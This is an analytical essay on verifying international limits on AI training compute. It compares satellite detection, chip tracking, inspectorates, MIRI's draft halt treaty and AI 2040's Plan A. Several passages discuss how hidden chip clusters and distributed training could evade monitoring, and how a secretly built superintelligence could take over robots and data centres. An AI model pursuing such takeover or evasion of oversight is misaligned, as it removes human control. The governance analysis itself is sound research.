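Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitoring problem into three tasks. Inspectors must prevent chips in monitored data centres from being used to break the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored data centres, and find existing chips located elsewhere. The first task corresponds to subgoals 1A, 1B and 2A, and the other two together make up 2B.

As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to monitored data centres. Governments could also halt production of new chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print their circuits. Neither measure would affect a hidden cluster that already has its chips. Random checks wouldn't help either, because inspectors can only sample records or chips that B has declared.

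Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing. Monitoring known chips would become more expensive, because more states and companies could break the rules, but it would still work. Searching gets harder because smaller clusters look more like ordinary buildings and there are more places to look. They cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

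Satellite images reliably reveal facilities that draw more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. This is based on a test in which software that searches such images for data centres found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents is hard to tell from other commercial buildings, and one with 100 has no distinctive outward signs.

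Sales records and company documents can help where images fail, but they often show only who owns the chips, not where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner, but the data centres it had identified held only about 3 million. It had looked only for large facilities, so a full search would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be only 0.05% of the world total, so an inventory would have to be extremely accurate to show that one was missing.

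Scher and Thiergart also think A should focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They point out that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, while chips pass through a narrow supply chain that is easier to monitor. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to look for chips made before the agreement.

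Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge several limits to their analysis. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study based on public information. It shows that facilities of that size can be detected, but smaller ones may be detectable too, and intelligence agencies may do better. The researchers looked only briefly at deliberate concealment, although they think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide. They also left out consumer graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

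### How soon a training limit could be verifiable

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more optimistic. In it, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement states could already verify, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of effort |
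|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

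The "political limits" mean that a state sharing knowledge or chips has to accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. A training limit falls under the data-centre row, which shows the largest change in the table. Harack and colleagues reached this judgement on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

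Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside the chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace a large part of the existing stock. The states would also need a jointly secured data centre where they could check one state's data without the other seeing it.

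Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about technology. They think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but physical access could often replace them. For example, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no one removes any. B would then have to let foreigners into buildings that contain some of its most valuable secrets.

The researchers also disagree about how far to rely on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence as three of their six layers, although they call the effectiveness of each unclear. Harack and colleagues think methods based on staff are too unreliable and raise too many security problems for an agreement to depend on them alone. Their caution seems right for a contest between major powers, since B could choose who knew about a violation. But these methods are the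 quickest to set up, so an agreement signed before the technical work was finished would have to rely on them heavily.

The "yes" in the table applies most clearly to data centres that A knows about. For undeclared sites, Harack and colleagues see an important role for intelligence and other methods that A can use without B's help. Five more years of work on taps and sensors might therefore do little to advance the weakest subgoal.

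A delay of five years would also make the search harder. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²³ by then. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced systems so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

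### Who would do the inspecting

Past treaties give some guidance on who should inspect. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Their article came out of a two-day workshop that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held in April 2026.

In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used inspectors from an international organisation in 5%. Treaties among several states used such inspectors in about 47% of cases. International organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data continuously, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. These figures show what states agreed to, but not which arrangements were best at finding violations.

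Continuous monitoring would be especially useful for a training limit, since a few random visits a year would usually miss a one-month run. An agreement between A and B alone would probably rely on their own inspectors, as the INF Treaty did, so they would need to plan for continuous monitoring from the start. If many states joined, an international inspectorate would spare them from organising hundreds of mutual inspections, and a violator would find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated.

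All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of monitoring come from treaties between two states, as do all seven that prohibit concealment. An agreement limiting AI training should include both kinds of clause, however many states join. A ban on concealment would let one state object to another's disguised building without first proving what was inside.

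Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose that unusual readings automatically trigger an inspection. States have hesitated to demand special inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally, and they might hesitate even more if the suspect were itself a great power. An automatic rule would also help with the weakest evidence, such as a single unexplained power reading, because no government would want to base a public accusation on it.

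Staffing could be a problem because international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to keep learning, because the systems they examined would change every year or two.

### The smallest violation a treaty could police

In known data centres, monitors could eventually detect quite small violations by taking more samples and installing better sensors. Hidden clusters are the main constraint on detection. The next table shows how many hidden H100s, running at 40% utilisation, would reach each cap in exactly a year, and roughly how much power they would draw.

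| Cap on a training run | Hidden H100s that would reach it in one year | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.08 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 80 MW |

To be sure no hidden cluster could break the cap within a year, A would need to find any cluster larger than the size the table lists for that cap. Satellites can do this for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP if B isn't hiding the building, and can almost do it for 10²⁶. They can't do it for 10²⁵ or 10²⁴, and the MIRI draft would require monitoring clusters with as few as 16 H100s. A state that wanted to enforce such a low limit would have to rely almost entirely on tracking chips and on people willing to talk.

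Even for 10²⁶ FLOP, the margin is small. A cluster too small for satellites to find can run for as long as the agreement lasts. In three years, 9,000 H100s could perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and better algorithms would make that computation more valuable each year. The satellite limit is also on power rather than on chips, so if new chips do twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW building will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

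Deliberate concealment increases the size of the smallest violation A can be sure of finding, perhaps by a factor of ten. A can't rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach even a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year.

A treaty could still set a cap lower than A can police everywhere. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would restrain every declared data centre, and a hidden run slightly above it might do little harm. Such a cap would be reasonable if the lowest plausible danger level were well above 10²⁷ FLOP. But if a dangerous system might need only 10²⁶ FLOP, the public evidence gives A no good reason to expect to find a well-hidden cluster in time.

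## The MIRI draft agreement: a halt with some chips unaccounted for

The strictest published proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. It is a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Its four authors belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team and include Barnett and the Scher of Scher and Thiergart.

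They aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of building such a system with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that governments could be much less pessimistic and still support a halt, because they would not accept even a 10% chance of extinction from any other source. The halt would last until, for example, researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

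The MIRI draft agreement starts from the premise that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once, but it is designed to work without full compliance. MIRI expects some chips to stay hidden and some forbidden research to continue, so the agreement sets its limits below the level MIRI considers dangerous. A violator who exceeded them would still have some way to go before reaching that level.

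### What the draft would ban

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The ban starts slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 model, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2026 would be about 250 times the limit, by the growth estimate used earlier. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models of any given size more capable. Older models have a separate limit because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the coalition could not stop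 people from using them, but it could try to prevent large modifications. It could also grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

States would have to register every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored facility if necessary. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. At 40% utilisation, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast.

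The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that other states could join later. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It had the same training thresholds, but its council would have had 15 states and decided most matters by majority.

Control by two governments may make the plan easier for the United States and China to accept, but it weakens the search for hidden chips. The November text requires every council member to approve an inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The earlier version required only a majority, and the Iran deal required five votes out of eight. The veto matters most for undeclared data centres, which are already the hardest to police, because inspectors would be permanently present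 at declared ones.

### A timetable with gaps in it

The draft gives each state 120 days to find and register all its clusters above the limit. An appendix on how to do this allows up to two years for the smallest clusters. It also lists how long a cluster of each size would take to complete a forbidden run under its faster assumptions.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
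|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

Below the top row, each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run. This applies the breakout-time condition to an inventory. The draft agreement can therefore tolerate an unregistered cluster of 50 chips for months, but not one of 10,000 for two days. Clusters of 100,000 chips could break the cap within hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where those are.

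The timetable protects the coalition only against clusters that the authorities find on schedule. If they miss 10,000 chips on the first day, their owner could break the cap the next day.

### Between 10,000 and 500,000 hidden chips

One co-author has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity would escape monitoring. Some owners might hide chips before the agreement took effect, and others might assemble clusters from hardware sold for other purposes, such as gaming. The co-author says nobody knows the real number, but thinks it would probably be too low to be a major concern.

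Even the upper figure assumes a very thorough search. If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were on average as fast as an H100, the coalition would have found 97.5% of them at the upper figure and 99.95% at the lower. The table shows what the missing chips could do at 990 TFLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, if one developer controlled them all. The middle row is the geometric mean of the lower and upper figures.

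| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 70,000 | 10 hours | 4 days | 42 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days |

Anywhere in this range, a covert project could break the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP before anyone was likely to stop it. The plan therefore depends on how far the cap is below the compute needed for a dangerous system. If such a system needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the coalition would have more than nine months to find a project with 10,000 chips but less than a week to find one with 500,000.

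In the earlier calculation, monitors who needed 60 days to find and stop a cluster could tolerate about 49,000 hidden chips at that danger level. If the true number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the author's range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that it is below 49,000. After a year in which algorithms improved threefold, the tolerable number would drop to about 16,000, and the chance that the true number is below it would drop to 12%. These percentages depend on an invented distribution, but they show that we can't tell from the guess whether the plan would work.

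The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because its range covers hidden chips all over the world, which may not all belong to one owner. If ten owners had 50,000 chips each and did not pool them, each would need 58 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the violator that matters most is a government, which could hide a large share of the total by itself.

The author's guess may also be too optimistic because Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, already above the top of the range. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where the Chinese authorities could find them, but the guess would hold only if the government looked for them and declared them.

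The same author expects the hidden chips to wear out over time, but knows of no good estimate of how fast. If 10% failed each year and nobody replaced them, 500,000 chips would take about 22 years to fall below 49,000. Algorithms improving by 11% a year would offset the loss, so the decline would help only if the coalition also held back research.

### The memory limit of April 2026

In April 2026 MIRI changed the registration rule. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original definition left it feasible to split a forbidden run among many small clusters that did not have to be registered. The draft already banned this, but monitors would have struggled to prove that any one cluster was part of a larger run.

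The amended rule also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and MIRI announced the result before publishing the full research report.

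A government could probably afford to pay twice as much. The extra sites would be a greater obstacle, because each needs equipment and visits from technicians who might talk. Suppose each site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed in a year. With 4,000 sites, the chance that at least one is exposed is 33%, and with 20,000 it is 86%. Exposing one site would not necessarily reveal the others, though MIRI expects that inspectors might find evidence linking them.

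The amendment came less than five months after the draft. A real treaty would need a way to make such corrections quickly. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### Banning research

Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research but see no alternative. Without restrictions, better algorithms would force the coalition to monitor smaller clusters every year. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another breakthrough of that size might come without warning.

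The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored facilities, and on the design and manufacture of faster AI chips. The technical body would decide whether each restricted activity is banned or only monitored. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that formerly developed AI. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and reports a common belief that only hundreds are critical.

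The provisions on restricted research are less developed than the rules on chips, and one author admits that the team has no precise definition of such research. The draft also assumes that some of it will continue. It has the technical body test lawful models regularly, partly to learn how far algorithms have improved despite the ban.

A serious objection is that research needs little hardware. One author cites early evidence suggesting that developers made about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing capacity than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds with experiments below 10²² FLOP. Limits on chips would have stopped only about a third. The author replies that researchers have to show that a new method works at larger scale before anyone can rely on it. Lawful runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved methods, so a covert researcher could not test a new one at that scale on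 monitored chips.

However, a covert project with 10,000 hidden H100s could run an experiment of 10²² FLOP in about 42 minutes, or 34 such experiments a day. The controls on research are therefore weakest when the controls on chips have already failed.

The same author guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. The number of hidden chips the coalition could tolerate would then take three years, rather than one, to fall from 49,000 to 16,000. That delay would be valuable, but the plan may need a halt of several decades.

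AI systems could also take over the research. Existing models would remain legal to run, so the coalition would have to check what users were asking them to do, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult this would be. Inspectors can interview 500 people, but they could not question models running on hidden chips. If one copy of a capable model needs eight chips, 10,000 hidden chips could run 1,250 copies. A copy is not equivalent to a leading researcher, but the gap may narrow. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, but more capable models have come out since.

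For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) wanted an early agreement. In November 2025 they believed their plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", and they kept those words when they published it in conference proceedings the following July. By then the claim was harder to defend, because companies had installed more chips and released better models.

### States that stay out

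Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If the United States and China both stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up, so the halt has to be global.

The draft uses access to hardware as the incentive to join. Members could own AI chips and run them under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could accept inspections without becoming a formal party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

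Critics worry that companies in countries outside the agreement would avoid its costs and undercut those inside, which would then lobby their own governments to leave. This is plausible for AI products in general, but less so for frontier models if members really control the chip supply, because a country without chips would have little to compete with. The danger is greater if a state joins, builds its own chip industry and then withdraws. The whole council would therefore have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, even to members.

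The plan also includes no alternative if the United States and China refuse to lead it. Eva B proposes that middle powers start their own coalition and use trade restrictions to press others, including the superpowers, to accept a verification system such as MIRI's. Such a coalition would need to control something the superpowers could not easily replace.

### From diplomacy to air strikes

The MIRI draft sets out a detailed sequence of responses to a violation.

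1. A party that suspects another asks for an explanation. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer.
2. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions.
3. States can restrict trade, assets and visas, or appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. As a last resort, they can take "protective actions", which include sabotage by computer, seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres.

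A state could take protective action without the council's permission if it had credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to gain territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

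The early steps may be too slow for a large violation. If a state waits five days for an explanation and another 24 hours for access to the site, 500,000 hidden chips could complete a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP in those six days.

The last step is too severe for a small violation. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whether a run uses 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP or a thousand times more. Stigler's warning against giving small and large offences the same punishment applies here. The draft does require protective actions to be proportionate, and the council could respond to a small breach with extra monitoring. But council decisions need consensus, so the United States and China could each block such measures against themselves. The other country would then have to choose between imposing its own sanctions, using force and doing nothing.

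Whether a threat of force is believable depends on what the attacker fears. Suppose that an air strike on another nuclear power has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, and that the attacker considers such a war half as bad as human extinction. The strike is worth the risk only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. A government that shared MIRI's views might well believe that striking a large covert project would do this, but it could hardly believe the same about a single training run slightly above the cap, and the violator would know that.

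Abecassis, a co-author, compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face a common threat. The comparison fits if both governments believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. Neither would then want to cheat, as in the stag hunt, and they would need force mainly against third parties. The comparison fits badly if one government comes to believe that it could control such a system, because that government would have the strongest motive to cheat, and using force against it would mean striking a nuclear-armed state.

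Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran then shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, and an attack on a known data centre could similarly end the inspections that keep other chips under control.

A state could also break out openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must remove or disable its large clusters. If it kept a million H100s instead, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three days. The MIRI paper acknowledges that notice periods and sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and building weapons. It mentions stronger measures that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or moving important data centres to third countries.

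A halt might also make cheating more rewarding, since a hidden project would have no lawful competitor ahead of it. The longer the halt lasted, the less the coalition would know about what such a project could achieve. One co-author has discussed letting the coalition run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as a covert one might have, but takes no firm position on whether it should. The project would give the monitors an estimate of the danger, but it would also develop the kind of AI that the agreement is meant to prevent.

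## AI 2040, Plan A: keeping monitored projects ahead of hidden ones

One way to make cheating less rewarding is to let lawful projects keep advancing, slowly and under observation, so that hidden ones stay behind them. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, recommends this. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* calls its recommended path Plan A, but does not predict that governments will take it.

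### The deal

Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow. In the scenario, companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop this. They declare where their AI chips are, move almost all of them to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors in. New chips go straight from the factory to these data centres, and other countries join the agreement later.

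Companies keep training better models, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. They have to publish what happens in their research data centres, including training methods and model designs, while model weights and customers' conversations stay private. Most progress comes from more computing power rather than better algorithms. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses once models are about as capable as the best human experts, and sets large numbers of them to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved.

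The plan is deliberately fast. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, argues that such agreements eventually fall apart, citing New START and the Iran deal. He concludes that the parties should get what they need from this one within a decade or two.

### What a hidden project would gain

Most proposals would deter cheating by raising the detection probability or the penalty. Plan A would instead lower G, the gain from an undetected violation in the inspection game. With the penalty at 30, cutting G from 100 to 1 lowers the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 77% to 3%.

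G depends on what the other projects do in the meantime. Suppose B hides 100,000 chips and the largest monitored project has two million. B's engineers find private improvements that triple its training efficiency each year. Under a halt, the monitored project stands still. Under Plan A, its computing grows fivefold a year for four years and 1.6-fold in the fifth, roughly the pace in the scenario, and then it pauses. Both projects can use published algorithms, so these give neither an advantage.

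| Years after signing | Monitored project's lead under a halt | Monitored project's lead under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20-fold | 20-fold |
| 1 | 7-fold | 33-fold |
| 2 | 2-fold | 56-fold |
| 3 | none: the hidden project is ahead | 93-fold |
| 5 | none | 82-fold |
| 7 | none | 9-fold |
| 9 | none | the two are level |

Apart from the growth rates, these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a hidden project with 100,000 chips could become the world's most advanced within three years of a halt, yet stay behind for most of a decade under Plan A. The later pause has the same weakness as a halt, because the hidden project starts to catch up once the monitored ones stop. The pause therefore can't safely last forever unless inspectors find the hidden project.

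AI 2040's own scenario is less favorable to a government that cheats. In it, the Chinese government builds a covert project under a hydroelectric power station, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the start of 2029 the world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 as much computing as the world uses for AI research. A reader worked out from the scenario that the project would need until about 2043 to match top human experts and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. The reader was baffled that this would take more than ten years, since lawful companies had been about a year from the goal in 2030 and their research was public. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on computing, and the covert project has very little of it.

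That reply assumes that good ideas need large experiments, so a small project falls behind even when it can read everything. A small project could keep up if good ideas mostly need clever people, and the evidence that MIRI cited on small experiments gives this view some support. In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan's model answered that sudden leaps in model design that work with little computing power have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A would make them more common. This is a reasonable guess about any one year, but the plan depends on it holding for about ten years.

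### How many chips could stay hidden

A hundred thousand chips are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. They would be 0.05% of the 200 million H100-equivalents that exist by 2029 in the scenario.

The AI Futures Project estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both sides were competent, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75% of 200 million, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. The 1.5% figure is therefore closer to a pessimistic estimate than a central one. Kokotajlo has also said that about 99%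 of useful computing is in large data centres, but that is where chips are now, and someone who wanted to hide chips could move them.

It is therefore modest to assume that the covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents. This number is a third of the supplement's median and lower than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had already brought into China.

Whether 1.5% is a small amount depends on what A fears. At the usual speed and utilisation, 1.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day. That would defeat an agreement with a fixed cap. It matters less under Plan A, because the monitored projects would already have done far larger runs, so B would gain no lead from a secret run of that size. But if A fears that anyone at all might build a superintelligence, the absolute number of hidden chips matters again, and the monitored projects' lead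 does little to reassure A.

The same difficulty affects chips that the monitors do know about. One reader quotes the plan as aiming for 99.99% confidence that monitors have verified 99.9% of computing power. In the scenario, total computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By 2033, an unverified 0.1% would equal a tenth of all the computing power that existed at signing, and by 2040 it would equal ten times that total. The AI Futures Project expects that by then better tools, including lie detectors, will make it very confident that no covert project exists. But in one reply, it puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI pauses at the level of top experts.

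### If a small project could move fast

Kokotajlo gave a more general argument in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. If a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's computing power, he argued, the leading companies could get there in a few months with theirs. Anyone who fears hidden projects therefore has even more reason to fear the present race. If AI progress instead needs enormous amounts of computing power, both the race and the hidden projects are slower and easier to govern.

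This is a good argument for preferring Plan A to no agreement, but a weaker one for thinking Plan A would work. The leading companies could outrun a fast covert project only if the deal let them go that fast, which it is meant to prevent. Kokotajlo answers that governments could adjust the speed of the monitored projects to keep them ahead. If small projects can move quickly, that adjustment would bring back much of the race, and governments would be making it without knowing how far the covert project had got.

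### The argument with readers over a full shutdown

One reader asked why governments with the will to carry out Plan A wouldn't go further and dismantle the chip industry by destroying many existing chips, the factories, and the machines that print circuits. The reader estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the deal if it collapsed.

The AI Futures Project replied that a shutdown was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would be a bigger problem in a shutdown. Under Plan A, those chips would bring little strategic advantage. After a shutdown, governments might still be arguing in 2040 about how to restart AI safely. By then the covert project could have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The group added that it wasn't obvious which plan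 would do better, even given its own model of covert projects.

The reader was not persuaded, arguing that governments frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories would not want a covert project and would bomb anyone else's. The reader put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70%, and pointed out that chips may break after about five years of use. The reader also argued that a superintelligence built in secret after a shutdown would have few robots or data centres to take over, so it would have to build its own in plain view. Under Plan A, it could try to take over the huge number that already existed.

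Another reader objected that fear doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. If AI looks more dangerous, governments will agree on a lower limit, but each can still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it. The two readers disagree, in effect, about whether the governments face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The point about robots is a harder objection to Plan A to answer. The plan makes a hidden project less likely to get ahead, but a project that did could do more with its lead.

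### Mutually assured compute destruction

The computing that keeps monitored projects ahead would be dangerous if the deal broke down. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a sympathetic critic of the plan, compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates while filling the city with dry wood. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Davidson applies this estimate to the growth in computing in the scenario and finds that if an explosion would have taken a year in 2030, a later one would be much shorter.

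| Year in which the deal collapses | Computing compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, which applies to computers built after signing. Each side's new chips would stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from the rival country. New data centres would also be built abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. Kokotajlo would use both methods, since engineers might find a way round the codes. If B left the deal to exploit its new computers, A would destroy them and B would destroy A's. Both would return to roughly the computing power they had at signing, so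 B would lose the advantage it had hoped to gain by leaving.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a related idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Zvi Mowshowitz describes compute destruction as a version of it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and the AI Futures Project agreed to add the missing citation after a complaint. Under Plan A, however, both countries would build their data centres to be easy to destroy.

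### Would either side carry out the threat?

Nuclear deterrence works because a state that launches its missiles expects missiles in return. Davidson points out that the same fear of retaliation works against Plan A, because it deters a state from punishing cheating by destroying the other side's computers.

Suppose A would lose a share x of everything it values if it destroyed both countries' new computers, and would lose everything if B's breakaway project succeeded or went wrong. If A thinks the project has probability q of ending in one of those two ways, it should carry out its threat to destroy the computers only if q is greater than x. In the first years of the deal x might be 10%, so a 30% risk would be enough to justify carrying out the threat. But x grows as the economy becomes more dependent on AI. By 2036 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and households receive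 a dividend whose value depends on computing. If x has reached 60% by then, A would tolerate a 30% risk, and B could predict this.

The total loss may be even greater. Davidson argues that if the chip factories survived, the cheat could quickly rebuild, and if the robots survived, they could quickly build new factories. The countries would have to destroy both, and with them most of the physical economy.

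Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the economic cost of destroying computers should be high, because governments would otherwise threaten each other's computers over tariffs. He wants the threat to deter only actions that a rival fears more than economic ruin, and would leave the rest to ordinary diplomacy. He said deterrence could fail if a new American president let companies start an intelligence explosion because of some real progress in alignment, and other countries were worried but too timid to act. He argued that the risk would then be fairly low, and that the world would at least have had several years to examine the safety case.

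This is reassuring only if the other countries judge the risk correctly. They could be badly wrong, and because the explosion might last days instead of a year, they would have less time to correct the mistake than if they had never signed. The plan could therefore leave the world worse off in some cases. Davidson thinks the faster explosion is a small drawback to anyone who considers catastrophe almost certain without a deal. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could make one possible.

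A crisis would put both states under time pressure. If A takes two days to detect a violation and three to decide how to respond, it can still act in time against a 15-day explosion, but not against one that lasts 14 hours. Even in the 15-day case, B might copy its new model's weights to a safe place, disable the coded switches or send troops to defend its data centres. A state that feared acting too late would be tempted to start its own explosion first.

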